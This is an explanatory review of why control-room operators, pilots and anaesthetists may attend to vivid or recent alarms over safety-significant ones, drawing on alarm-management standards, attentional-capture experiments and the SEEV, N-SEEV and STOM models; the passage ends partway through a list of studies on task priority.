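# Why salience and recency can outweigh safety significance when several automated systems report at once

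## What alarms tell an operator, and what is being claimed

Many industrial plants, aircraft and hospital devices run automatically while a person, the operator, supervises and steps in when something goes wrong. The operator may be a controller in a chemical plant, a pilot, or a nurse with several patients on monitors. Automated systems report trouble through alarms, and when several arrive together the operator has to take them in some order. Research on attention and on alarm systems suggests that operators often go first to the loudest, brightest or newest alarm while a more dangerous condition waits, though the evidence is mixed. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this problem comes from refineries, chemical works and power stations, where engineers have written the most about alarms.

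### The path of one alarm

An alarm is a signal that a measured value or condition has crossed a set limit and needs a timely response. A former inspector for the UK's Health and Safety Executive argues in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* that a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can define the response. Many systems fail this test because control software makes it easy to attach an alarm to almost any condition. The ergonomist Stanton points out in *Alarm initiated activities* that engineers also disagree about what the word "alarm" means. Some define an alarm as something that attracts attention and others as a piece of information, and a signal can do one of these well and the other badly.

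In Stanton's example, a pump fills a tank from a storage vessel, and a sensor on the pump sends its reading to the control system. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) includes a data-flow diagram in which readings go both to the system that runs the process and to a separate safety system. Either system can generate an alarm when a reading passes its setpoint, the limit that engineers have chosen for that value. Engineers place the setpoint short of the value at which harm begins, so the time the operator has to act depends on the size of that gap and how fast the value is moving.

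The pump's temperature rises past the setpoint, and the alarm appears on a screen or panel with a sound and a flashing light. The operator, who is busy setting up equipment further down the line (the ongoing task), hears the sound and acknowledges the alarm by pressing a button or touching the screen. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's guide *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), acknowledgement silences the sound and turns the flashing light steady, and the light goes out only when the condition returns to normal. Acknowledging the alarm therefore removes most of what made it noticeable, while the pump is as hot as before. If the operator then turns to something else, the pump alarm will stand out less than any new alarm, whatever the two alarms mean.

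The operator must next diagnose the problem, because the alarm shows that the pump is hot but not why. The pump may be faulty, the storage vessel empty, the supply pipe blocked or leaking, or a valve closed. Stopping the pump clears the alarm but leaves the cause in place. If the cause is a closed valve, the operator can instead find it, open it, and check back until the alarm resets. Stanton divides this work into observing, accepting, analysing, investigating, correcting and monitoring. Control-room engineers told Stanton that after accepting an alarm they make a fairly rapid analysis, then ignore it, watch it, try a superficial fix or investigate. Even when they suspect that an alarm needs investigation, they may try the quick fix first to see what happens. During that rapid analysis, the operator has little to go on except how the signal looks and sounds, its label, and what they already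 know about the plant.

### Lists, tiles and priorities

Control rooms show alarms in two main ways. An alarm tile is a fixed panel position that lights up for one particular alarm. An alarm list is a screen of text lines giving the time, priority and type of each alarm, usually with the newest at the top. Because tiles stay in place, an operator can learn to recognise a fault from the pattern of lights. On a list with the newest at the top, each new alarm pushes the older ones down and, in a busy spell, off the screen. The display itself therefore favours recent alarms, regardless of the operator's psychology. Designers can choose a different order, and *Alarm Systems* (2024), the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association guide known as EEMUA 191, has a separate section on where new alarms should go on the list.

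Designers also give each alarm a priority, often high, medium or low, based on how bad the consequence would be and how soon it would come. The display signals this priority with a colour, sound or marker. Priority is therefore the designers' advance estimate of how much an alarm matters. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that about 80 per cent of the alarms that operators receive should be low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. If a plant has many more high-priority alarms than that, either it is grossly unsafe or its designers have assigned the priorities wrongly.

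### Nuisance alarms, floods and manageable rates

A nuisance alarm is one that is false, repeated or needs no action. A common kind is the chattering alarm, which switches on and off repeatedly as a value hovers around its setpoint. A few badly configured alarms can produce most of the activations an operator receives. *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, by the alarm consultant Hollifield, describes a system in which ten alarms accounted for 76 per cent of all activations, and two of those went off about 48,000 times in 30 days. The IChemE Safety Centre's target for the ten most frequent alarms is under 1 per cent of the load, and it rates anything above 5 per cent as poor. Where each activation brings a new sound and flash, a chattering alarm is always salient and recent, even though it means almost nothing.

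Most of the figures for how many alarms an operator can handle come from two documents, EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2. EEMUA 191 first appeared in 1999. Its fourth edition came out in late 2024, and Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported that it has a new structure and updated terms. The current edition of ISA-18.2 is the International Society of Automation (ISA)'s *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and ISA has since begun work on a third revision. IChemE Safety Centre collected the rates below from the 2016 ISA standard, its IEC counterpart and the 2013 third edition of EEMUA 191.

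| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | about 2 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | up to 20 | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | up to 2.5% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a day or longer | under 5 (ISA, IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | up to 20 | more than 20 |

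The first row assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the value start to recover. One alarm every ten minutes comes to roughly 150 a day, which Hollifield calls likely to be acceptable, and two come to roughly 300, the "maximum manageable". These are estimates, and Hollifield acknowledges that the time needed depends on the alarm. A stopped pump needs a restart, and an operator can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. A high level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets could come from too much flow in, too little flow out, or many combinations of the two, so an operator might handle only a few such alarms in an hour.

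An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The usual threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites 50 to 300 alarms a minute for a major incident at a nuclear power station. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994.

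An average can hide short floods of alarms. Hollifield describes a plant that averaged 138 alarms a day over a week, well within the target, but had one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. Hollifield's estimate, admittedly simplistic, treats all alarms above ten per ten minutes as likely to go unread. By that count the operators missed 182 alarms, but the count doesn't show which ones.

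### Alarms as directed attention

In an influential 1995 paper in the journal *Ergonomics*, David Woods, a researcher in human-machine cooperation, treated an alarm as an attempt to direct another person's attention. A considerate colleague who needs to interrupt someone looks at what that person is doing, picks a moment, and gives enough of a hint for them to decide whether to stop. Alarm designers also interrupt people, but they have to plan the interruption months or years ahead, without seeing what the operator will be doing when it comes.

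If the signal carries no hint, the operator is stuck in a paradox, which Sarter (2005), in *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing in Support of Preattentive Reference*, takes from Woods. The operator must break off the ongoing task, turn to the alarm and find out what it is about, only to decide then whether breaking off was worthwhile. The cost of switching comes before the information that would justify it. Woods's answer was that an alarm must let the operator judge whether to switch without switching fully. Such a signal has to meet three conditions:

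1. The operator can pick it up while carrying on with other work.
2. It conveys what the interruption means and how much it matters.
3. The operator can evaluate it without giving it full, focused attention.

Woods called this preattentive reference. An alarm that doesn't provide it can lead to two opposite errors, which Sarter describes using earlier terms from Kara Latorella. In an unintentional dismissal, the operator notices the signal but misjudges its significance and continues the ongoing task. In a preemptive integration, the operator drops the ongoing task and does the new one immediately, whether or not it is important enough to justify the interruption.

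There is some evidence that telling people what is waiting helps them. Sarter reports an experiment in which 48 people did a simulated air traffic control task while other tasks waited for them. One group automatically received information about how urgent each waiting task was and whether it was visual, another could ask for it, and a third had none. The group that received it automatically did better at air traffic control. But participants had to glance away from their traffic to read the information on the screen, so the design fell short of Woods's third condition. It is less clear whether anyone can judge an alarm's importance without focused attention, because the features that vision researchers call preattentive are ones like colour, contrast and size.

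### Salience, recency and safety significance

Salience is how strongly a signal stands out from its surroundings through brightness, colour, contrast, size, motion, sound or sudden onset. Recency is how recently a report arrived. An untrained visitor to a control room could point to the most salient alarm and the most recent one. Safety significance is how much harm a condition could cause if nobody acts, and how soon. A hot pump may be trivial if a spare is running, or urgent if it supplies cooling water to a reactor, and only someone who knows the plant can tell which. Some dangers produce no signal to compare. For example, a trend, or gradual change in a value over time, may become dangerous before it crosses any setpoint.

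Even operators who know the plant can disagree about how to classify an alarm. In *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, Atkinson (2015) had qualified process operators, all with at least three years' experience, work through scripted faults in a realistic simulator and sort each alarm into one of five categories, from "action" down to "nuisance". Thirteen operators rated 28 alarms in one scenario and spread one of those alarms across all five categories. Six operators rated 23 alarms in the other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.18 and 0.20 for the two scenarios.

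Atkinson's main conclusion was that the questionnaire, which EEMUA 191 had recommended for years, is unreliable. That may explain most of the disagreement among the operators. They were also rating usefulness, which is not quite the same as danger, and alpha tends to be low when most ratings fall at one end of the scale, as they did here (all thirteen operators gave one alarm the top category). Still, the operators saw the same alarms in the same order on the same plant, and they should have agreed more if significance were as obvious as a flashing light.

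### Three claims in one

The idea that vivid or recent reports win over dangerous ones combines three statements, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. Capture: vivid signals draw attention beyond their importance.
2. Recency: late reports get extra attention, or extra weight in the operator's judgement, because they are late.
3. Displacement: as a result, small sudden events push aside serious slow ones.

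Capture is hard to test in a working control room because the vivid alarms on a well-designed plant are mostly the important ones, so an operator who goes to the red light first may simply be following the priorities. The informative cases are those in which the most salient alarm is not the most significant. If operators chose a dull but serious alarm over a bright but trivial one as often and as fast as when the two looked alike, that would count against capture. If their eyes went to the bright alarm for half a second and they then dealt with the serious one, capture would be real but would hardly matter for safety.

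Looking first at the newest alarm is different from relying too heavily on the latest evidence when working out what is wrong, so these two effects of recency should be treated separately. The newest alarm is also usually the one still flashing, so to separate recency from salience, researchers would have to compare older and newer reports that look the same. Evidence against the claim would be operators giving older reports equal or greater weight, or staying with the problem they already have. Stanton reviews some evidence of the latter, from experiments published in 1989 by Neville Moray and Ian Rotenberg, in which people dealing with one fault would not take action on another. Their eye movements showed that they looked at a fault many times before they intervened, and Moray and Rotenberg thought the most likely explanation was that they wanted to finish dealing with the first fault.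 Psychologists call this tendency to stay with the older fault cognitive lockup. People may still look first at the newest alarm, but the experiments suggest that they do not necessarily act on it first.

Displacement is the claim that matters most for safety, and it is the hardest to support with evidence. It is true only if the operator would have caught the serious trend had the small event not happened. If operators miss the same trend just as often on a quiet shift, the trend was hard to see or had no alarm on it, and the small event made no difference. Evidence that operators dealt with the small event and returned to the trend with time to spare would also count against displacement. Operators can also neglect a trend for reasons unrelated to vividness or novelty. For example, an operator may sensibly clear a two-minute fault first, then find that the next one takes an hour. Accident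 reports seldom separate these possibilities because investigators have no matching shift without the distraction to compare with the one that went wrong.

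## How vivid signals capture attention

Unlike accident investigators, laboratory researchers can give people the same task hundreds of times, with and without a vivid distraction. The best-known experiments of this kind grew out of a question about road signs. Around 1990, while the psychologist Jan Theeuwes was studying driver behaviour at a Dutch research institute, a transport engineer asked him which of two very conspicuous signs drivers would look at first. Theeuwes found no clear answer in the literature, so he designed a task to get one.

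### Colour, sudden onset and motion

Theeuwes (2026), in *35+ years of the additional singleton task*, describes the standard version of the task. People look for a green diamond among green circles and report whether the line inside it is horizontal or vertical. On some trials, one of the circles is red. The red circle is never the target, yet people answer about 20 to 30 milliseconds more slowly when it is there. Practising for 2,000 trials did not shrink the delay. The delay disappeared when Theeuwes used a colour that stood out less than the diamond did.

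Slower answers could mean that the red circle drew people's attention, or only that an extra odd item made the diamond harder to pick out. To test between these explanations, Theeuwes put letters inside the shapes. People were slower when the letter in the red circle conflicted with the letter in the diamond, which suggests that they had attended to the circle long enough to take in its letter.

The delay is far longer when the distraction comes as a surprise. In experiments by Adam and colleagues, which Theeuwes reviews, a distractor that appeared only once in the whole session delayed people by roughly 370 to 580 milliseconds. Some of that may be time spent recovering from the surprise after attention has already moved. In *Wouldn't It Be Nice to Not Fall for It Twice*, Fuchs-Leitner, Horstmann and Ansorge (2026) swapped the colours of target and distractor without warning and found that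 prior experience of such a surprise did not abolish the effect.

A sudden appearance tends to draw attention more strongly than an odd colour. *The Attentional Capture Debate* (Theeuwes, 2023) describes a classic experiment by Jonides and Yantis in which people searched for a letter in displays where one letter was red and the rest were green. The red letter was the target no more often than any other, and people did not start with it. But in the same kind of search, letters that appeared abruptly attracted attention.

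In *The dual impact of irrelevant visual onsets*, Dissegna, Betteto and colleagues (2025) measured how long sudden flashes keep affecting people who see them repeatedly. Twenty-five people judged which way a small striped patch at the centre of a screen was tilted. On a fifth of the trials, a white disk flashed off to one side just before the patch appeared. The disk slowed people by 35 milliseconds in the first 100 trials but by only 9 in the last 100. Other groups, who saw the disk on half or four-fifths of the trials, ended up answering faster when it flashed, because they could use it to predict when the patch would appear.

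Operators may get used to a chattering alarm in the same way, so it may not keep drawing their attention as strongly as its flashing would suggest. The comparison is loose, though, because the disk always came 100 milliseconds before the patch, and people get used to an onset faster when they can predict its timing. Many alarms are also much rarer than one trial in five.

Movement has a similar effect, but it depends on the task. In *Avoidance of capture by motion onset*, Nair, Ma and Abrams (2026) showed people six grey shapes and asked them to find the odd one out, either a diamond among hexagons or a hexagon among diamonds. On half the trials, one of the other shapes began to rotate. The researchers had told participants that the rotating shape would never be the target, but it still slowed their responses from 998 to 1,057 milliseconds and made them slightly less accurate. When a new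 group looked for a circle among four different shapes, the rotating shape made no measurable difference. People could disregard the movement only when they knew exactly what they were looking for, rather than searching for anything unusual.

### The dispute over automatic capture

Psychologists have disagreed since the early 1990s about how to interpret results like these. Theeuwes proposed that the most salient item always gets the first shift of attention, whatever the person intends. Charles Folk, Roger Remington and colleagues proposed in 1992 that a vivid item attracts attention only if it matches something the person is looking for. On their account, people searching for an odd shape are in effect looking for anything odd, so the red circle distracts them because of their task.

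The two sides had trouble refuting each other. Researchers can't directly observe what a person is set to look for, so Folk and Remington could explain almost any case of capture by supposing that the person was set to look for a feature the distractor shared. And if a distractor caused no delay, Theeuwes could reply that attention had gone to it but left too quickly to slow the person's answer measurably.

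Nicholas Gaspelin and Steven Luck offered a compromise, which they call signal suppression. They think a salient item always produces a signal that would draw attention, but people can learn to suppress this signal before it takes effect. In one experiment, they tracked people's eyes during a search for a particular shape. The first eye movement landed on an odd-coloured shape less often than on an average shape of the ordinary colour. This was true even of the fastest movements, at about 175 milliseconds, which left little time for attention to shift to the odd-coloured shape and back. When the researchers instead asked people to find whichever shape was unique, people's eyes went to the odd-coloured shape more often than to the others.

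In 2021 the main advocates of all three positions jointly wrote *Progress toward resolving the attentional capture debate* (Luck, Gaspelin and colleagues). They agreed that sudden onsets and odd colours automatically produce a signal that captures attention if the person has no particular goal, and that people can prevent this capture if they are suitably prepared for the task. They still disagreed about how far a person's goals can weaken the signal from a colour or other feature in advance.

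The debate continued after the agreement. Eimer (2021) replied in *Why signal suppression cannot resolve the attentional capture debate*, and Theeuwes argued in 2023 that the suppression experiments had used displays in which the target was hard to spot, so people had to search item by item and missed the vivid distractor because they were concentrating on a small area. Theeuwes and Wang had found suppression in displays of four shapes and capture in displays of ten. But Theeuwes's 2026 review also reports two recent studies that varied the size of the area people attended to. Neither found that capture depended on whether the distractor lay inside that area.

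Folk and Remington have changed their view of sudden onsets. They found that onsets captured attention even when people were looking for a colour, as long as the onsets were rare, appearing on about 20 per cent of trials. However, *Novel tests of capture by irrelevant abrupt onsets* reports no such capture during a search for colour. It also notes that people in work by Adams and colleagues could reduce the pull of onsets on their eyes but not eliminate it. Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer (2025) still described resistance to capture as a matter of vigorous debate in *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression*.

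The dispute matters less in a control room than in a laboratory. Operators are supposed to watch for flashing lights, so both original theories predict that a flashing light will attract their attention. In most of the experiments where people ignored a vivid item, they had a precise target, such as a circle, whereas an operator waiting for an unknown fault has no such target. The theories make different predictions when an operator is searching for one particular reading. The operator might then ignore a flashing light, which is dangerous if that light is the serious alarm.

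The laboratory delays are also too short to matter much for safety by themselves. Capture becomes dangerous only if people keep returning to the vivid signal, or start work on it and neglect the others. Researchers can't observe either behavior in a task that ends with one key press.

### The SEEV model

To predict where people look over several minutes, Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies aviation, and his colleagues developed a model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a program that simulates pilots. For each area of interest (AOI), such as a dial or a window, the program calculates

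P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the area, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects attention. Gore and colleagues call the result a probability, but it works more like a score, since the formula doesn't restrict it to values between 0 and 1.

This program assigns salience (S) to events, so a display has none until something happens on it. A change without brightening scores 1, a change with brightening scores 2, a brighter item that also moves scores 3, and repeated flashing scores 4.

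Effort (EF) is the work needed to look at the area, and it is the only term that makes looking there less likely. The program calculates it by dividing the angle between the area and the person's current point of gaze by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. In a control room, effort may include calling up another page on the screen.

Expectancy (EX) is how often the person expects something to change in a given place. Modellers usually estimate it from how often the information there actually changes. A light aircraft in turbulence keeps rolling and pitching, so the pilot often checks the horizon line. During a steady descent, the altimeter changes at a constant rate, and the model gives it an expectancy of zero. A dangerous but steady trend would score just as low, which fits other evidence that people can miss gradual changes.

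Value (V) is how much it matters to look at the area. The modeller gives each of the person's current tasks an importance, multiplies it by the area's relevance to that task, and adds the results. In one example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display has relevances of 0 and 0.4, so its value is 0.08.

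Value is a poor match for safety significance because it describes how important an area usually is for the tasks the person has in mind, whereas safety significance depends on what is going wrong. If a pump on a quiet page starts to overheat, the page's value stays the same unless the operator already suspects the pump.

Suppose an operator can look at either a flashing minor alarm or a dangerous trend on another page. All four weights are 1, and the scores are on an arbitrary scale. Dividing each signal's total by the sum of both totals gives roughly the share of looks it receives.

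| | Flashing minor alarm | Dangerous trend |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (S) | 3 | 0 |
| Effort (EF) | 1 | 2 |
| Expectancy (EX) | 2 | 1 |
| Value (V) | 1 | 4 |
| Total: S − EF + EX + V | 5 | 3 |
| Share of looks | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Total without salience | 2 | 3 |
| Share of looks without salience | 40% | 60% |

The minor alarm gets most of the operator's looks even though the trend has four times its value. If the operator acknowledges the alarm and the flashing stops, the alarm's salience falls. If it falls to zero, the trend gets 60 per cent of the looks.

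The result also depends on the weights. With a salience weight of s, the alarm's total is 3s + 2 and the trend's is still 3, so the two are equal when s is one third. An operator who gives salience less than a third of the weight of each other factor would look at the trend more often, even while the alarm was flashing. The practical question is therefore how much weight trained people give to salience.

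In Gore and colleagues' program, effort, expectancy and value can't exceed 1, while salience can reach 4. A flashing alert can therefore outweigh everything else until the simulated pilot has looked at it. This is built into the program, so its output isn't evidence that real pilots behave this way. SEEV also predicts only where people look, and choosing between whole tasks involves other considerations. It has little to do with sound, although the urgency of an alarm sound can affect people wherever they are looking.

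### Missed mode changes and the noticing model

Pilots' trouble with cockpit automation tested whether people notice the signals that designers meant them to notice. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and height, according to a report by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). Depending on the mode, the autopilot may or may not take its target altitude from the programmed flight plan. The researchers found that some pilots wrongly assumed that all vertical navigation modes used the flight plan.

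The aircraft can also change mode without any action by the pilot. A small panel, the flight mode annunciator, shows the current mode and highlights changes. Pilots often miss these changes, even though the highlight appears suddenly and sudden onsets capture attention in the laboratory. In one study, twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator while researchers tracked their eyes. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and height far more than the mode indications, and frequently failed to notice automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

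A signal's salience depends on its surroundings. Mark Nikolic, James Orr and Nadine Sarter showed people simulated mode changes on displays that differed in clutter, layout and how much the change stood out. A new signal is harder to notice if its colour resembles the background or if other things nearby are moving. The white disk in Dissegna's experiment flashed on an otherwise black screen, whereas an alarm on a busy control-room display has much more to compete with.

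Wickens and colleagues extended SEEV to predict such failures. Their noticing model, N-SEEV, first moves a simulated gaze around the cockpit according to the four SEEV terms. An event then occurs, with its own salience, expectancy and value, and the model records how long the gaze takes to reach it. The time varies from run to run because the gaze may be near the event or far from it when the event occurs. The gaze moves twice a second, and the model counts the event as missed if the gaze has not reached it after 7.5 seconds, or about 15 looks. Repeating the simulation many times gives a predicted miss rate.

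*NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports two tests of the model. Predictions from the SEEV part correlated at 0.85 with how pilots divided their looking across the 747 cockpit, accounting for a little under three quarters of the variation. Predictions of noticing correlated above 0.95 with Nikolic, Orr and Sarter's results for both speed and accuracy.

The researchers ran the model repeatedly to find the settings, including the two looks a second and the 7.5-second limit, that best matched the Nikolic data, and then reported how well it matched. The correlation above 0.95 for noticing therefore shows only that the tuned model can reproduce those results. To show that it can predict anything, they needed data from elsewhere.

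### How often pilots miss unexpected events

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators met unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path, or a warning light. Across all the conditions, the pilots missed 32 per cent of these events.

How often pilots missed an event depended on where it was and on whether they had already had an unexpected event in that session. In the table, a "first surprise" is the first or only unexpected event in a pilot's session. A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned route as a path or tunnel for the pilot to follow.

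| Event | Missed |
|---|---|
| Outside the window, first surprise | 50% |
| Outside the window, after an earlier surprise | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit, first surprise | 41% |
| Inside the cockpit, after an earlier surprise | 41% |
| Outside, first surprise, with a highway-in-the-sky display | 55% |
| Outside, first surprise, without that display | 33% |

After one surprise, pilots were much better at spotting events outside the window, but they showed no such improvement inside the cockpit. This puzzled Wickens and colleagues, who suspected that the groups of studies differed in other ways. For instance, more of the first-surprise studies used the highway display, which may have inflated the 50 per cent figure. The miss rate also varied with the phase of flight, from 20 per cent while taxiing to 50 per cent on departure, but the departure figure comes from a single study with eight pilots.

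Simulator rates like these may not carry over to real flights. Wickens and colleagues wanted to include accident reports, but in nearly all the relevant ones the pilots eventually detected the problem, often very quickly if it affected how the aircraft handled. It was not possible to establish from the reports how long the pilots had taken. The simulated events were also typically not very noticeable and happened away from the centre of the pilot's vision.

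Wickens and colleagues then compared N-SEEV's predictions with the miss rates in six conditions, which varied the event's location, how surprising it was, and whether the highway display was on. The correlation was 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the real rate, and four were within 7. That is a fair result for studies that differed so much, but a correlation based on six points has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level (two-sided). The test was also not fully independent, since one reason the researchers gave for the 7.5-second limit was that it produced the best correlation with these same data.

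More importantly for the claim about capture, the six conditions did not vary salience. The model represented every event as a grey circle, and the researchers changed only the circle's position and the expectancy and value settings. The correlation of 0.73 is therefore evidence that expectations, values and distance affect what pilots notice. The evidence that N-SEEV handles salience correctly comes from the Nikolic experiment, which the researchers had tuned the model to fit.

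The highway display drew pilots' attention away from a dangerous event, but they were using it to fly the aircraft. Wickens and colleagues modelled its effect by raising the expectancy and value of the main flight instrument, without changing salience. A pilot who misses an aircraft on the runway because of the display has neglected a serious threat for a useful instrument, not for a bright but trivial alarm.

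Wickens and colleagues also used the model to simulate a pilot who had to watch a traffic display to keep clear of other aircraft. The predicted miss rate for a surprising event outside was 52 per cent. It rose to 83 per cent when the pilot also had to deal with an engine failure, which the researchers represented by narrowing the simulated field of view. The 83 per cent rate was not observed in real pilots, and the simulation left out the second pilot, who might have caught some of the missed events.

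### What model comparisons show about skilled people

If training teaches people where the important information is and how often it changes, expectancy and value might explain nearly all of their looking, and a flashing light would draw little more attention than it warrants. Modellers can test this by setting the weights on salience and effort to zero. Wickens and others regard the resulting EV model as a standard for good scanning because it includes only the factors that ought to guide an expert. In the invented example above, the EV model exactly reverses the result. The alarm's total becomes 3 and the trend's 5, so the trend gets 62.5 per cent of the looks.

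Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021) applied the expectancy and value (EV) model to 61 anaesthetists in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*. The anaesthetists wore eye trackers while they put a mannequin under general anaesthesia. Three specialists set the expectancy and value scores for four groups of things to look at, such as the patient and the monitoring equipment, in each of five phases of the procedure. The model's predictions correlated at 0.78 with the time the anaesthetists spent looking at each group. Grundgeiger and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which adding effort, or both salience and effort, did not improve the fit for experts.

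This is good evidence that vivid signals don't dominate skilled people's attention in general. Experience made no difference, since the model fitted junior anaesthetists (just over a year of practice on average) as well as seniors with nearly nine years. But the juniors were already qualified doctors, and the procedure was fairly routine. Earlier research had found differences between juniors and seniors only when something went badly wrong, such as a severe allergic reaction.

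These comparisons are poorly suited to alarms because they use the total time people spend looking at each area over several minutes, and a flashing alarm may affect only a second or two of it. If a minor alarm drew a nurse's eyes away just as a serious reading changed, the totals would barely differ. A model without salience could fit the totals very well and still fail to predict what the nurse noticed at that moment.

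Researchers need to record responses to individual signals to detect the effect of salience. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, report tests of SEEV and a noticing extension with people who monitored several displays, with or without other tasks. The models predicted performance well and captured effects of both the signals and people's knowledge and goals. It therefore seems likely that expectancy and value mostly determine where trained people look over time, while salience has more influence on how soon they notice a particular event.

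The anaesthetists also missed things despite scanning well. While they were inserting the breathing tube, the mannequin's heart rate dropped suddenly from 74 to 51 beats a minute, and only 13 of the 61 noticed. They were spending over 90 per cent of their time looking at the patient and about half a per cent at the monitoring equipment, much as the EV model predicted. How closely their scanning fit the model during this phase correlated only weakly (about 0.26) with how many clinical changes they noticed.

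The researchers had also staged distractions, including a phone call and a light that went out. They worried that these had made the scenario too hard, so they repeated it without them with twelve more anaesthetists, who still answered only about half of the clinical questions correctly. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small effect from the distractions, and none of the distractions was an urgent-looking alarm. But the result suggests that the anaesthetists missed the changes because inserting the tube took nearly all their attention.

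## How overloaded people choose what to deal with next

An operator who notices an alarm still has to decide whether and when to act on it. A nurse who hears a monitor while measuring out a drug can go to the patient, finish the dose first, or guess that the alarm will clear by itself. SEEV covers only where people look, so it can't predict what the nurse will do. Wickens and colleagues built a companion model for such choices, and tests of it give the most direct laboratory evidence on how much a task's importance affects what overloaded people do next.

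### The pull of waiting tasks and the hold of the ongoing one

Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015) set out the Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM) model in *Discrete task switching in overload*. It covers situations in which a person has several tasks and can do only one at a time. At each step, the model gives a probability that the person will stay with the ongoing task and a probability of switching to each of the waiting tasks. Those probabilities depend on four properties of the tasks.

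| Property | A waiting task attracts more if it | The ongoing task holds more if it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | has a noticeable signal | (does not apply) |
| Priority | is important | is important |
| Interest | is engaging | is engaging |
| Difficulty | is easy | had no clear effect in early studies; may hold more if hard |

A task can be interesting without being important. A driver may find a phone call more engaging than driving, even though driving matters more. A task's priority comes from instructions or from an analysis of the job, so it resembles the priority that designers give an alarm.

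In STOM, salience describes the signal that a task is waiting. A sound is more salient than a message on a screen, and both are more salient than no signal at all, when the person has to remember the task, as a pilot might have to remember to lower the landing gear. An ongoing task has no salience because the person is already doing it. A flashing light can therefore help draw an operator to a minor fault, but other factors have to keep the operator working on it.

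Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues, in *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, give the original formula for a waiting task:

Attractiveness = P + I + S − D

The letters stand for priority, interest, salience and difficulty. They have equal weights, and difficulty is subtracted from the sum of the other three. Suppose we score each from 1 to 5. A flashing pump alarm that takes one click to clear might have P = 1, I = 2, S = 5 and D = 1, for a total of 7. A tank level that is creeping up for no obvious reason might have P = 5, I = 3, S = 1 and D = 4, for a total of 5. The operator would probably go to the pump alarm, although it has the lowest possible priority.

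The light is only part of the reason. Under these assumptions, a serious condition also ranks lower when it is hard to diagnose. If the tank problem were as easy as the pump alarm, its total would be 8 and it would rank first even while the alarm was flashing. However, equal weights were only a starting point, and the experiments give little support for the weight on priority.

### What the meta-analysis measured

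Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria based the model partly on a meta-analysis of 31 experiments. The firmest result of the meta-analysis is that people tend to stay with what they are doing. Across 25 estimates from 15 studies, they stayed about 60 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 58 to 62 per cent. The switching rate ranged from 28 to 48 per cent, below half in every case.

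Switching seems to take effort. In one study, people fluent in two languages switched between them 35 per cent of the time, while those stronger in English than Spanish switched 24 per cent of the time.

In many of the experiments, researchers asked people to do two tasks equally often and in a random order. Someone who followed those instructions perfectly would stay on the same task half the time, so the 60 per cent is ten percentage points above chance. Most choices also came within about a second of the previous one. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how likely an operator is to finish a repair before answering the next alarm.

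Wickens and colleagues suggest that one step in the model lasts 0.7 seconds, because that was the shortest time pilots spent on any task in an earlier simulator study. If people had a 40 per cent chance of leaving a task at every step, they would stay for an average of 2.5 steps, or less than two seconds. People stay much longer than that with a job such as repairing a pump. The 40 per cent figure is good evidence that people prefer to stay with a task, but it doesn't measure how strong that preference is over minutes.

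In 11 experiments that offered an easier and a harder task, people chose the easier one 63 per cent of the time, give or take 5 points. The preference appeared in 10 of the 11, and the exception had only 10 participants.

Choosing the easy task first is often sensible. If one fault takes 2 minutes to fix and another takes 20, an operator who starts with the shorter job fixes them after 2 and 22 minutes, an average of 12. In the other order, the operator fixes them after 20 and 22 minutes, an average of 21. But starting with the shorter job can be harmful when the longer one has a deadline. If the longer fault will cause damage after 21 minutes, the operator has to fix it first, because otherwise the repair won't be finished until 22 minutes.

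The evidence on the other properties was much thinner. For salience, Wickens and colleagues inferred from studies of interruptions that a sound is 12 per cent more salient than a visual signal. They also used a study in an intensive care unit, in which a visible reminder gave a task a 28 per cent advantage over having no reminder. Neither figure comes from comparing a salient minor task with a less salient serious one. For interest, they relied on a study of people who were searching for information but were not overloaded, and who preferred topics they found engaging to ones they found easy.

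Only three studies bore on priority:

- Janssen and Brumby had people dial a phone number by hand while steering. When the instructions emphasised driving, people favoured steering over dialling by about two to one.
- Raby and Wickens put pilots under heavy workload in a flight simulator. Priority affected how long the pilots stayed with a task once they had started it, but not clearly whether they switched to it.
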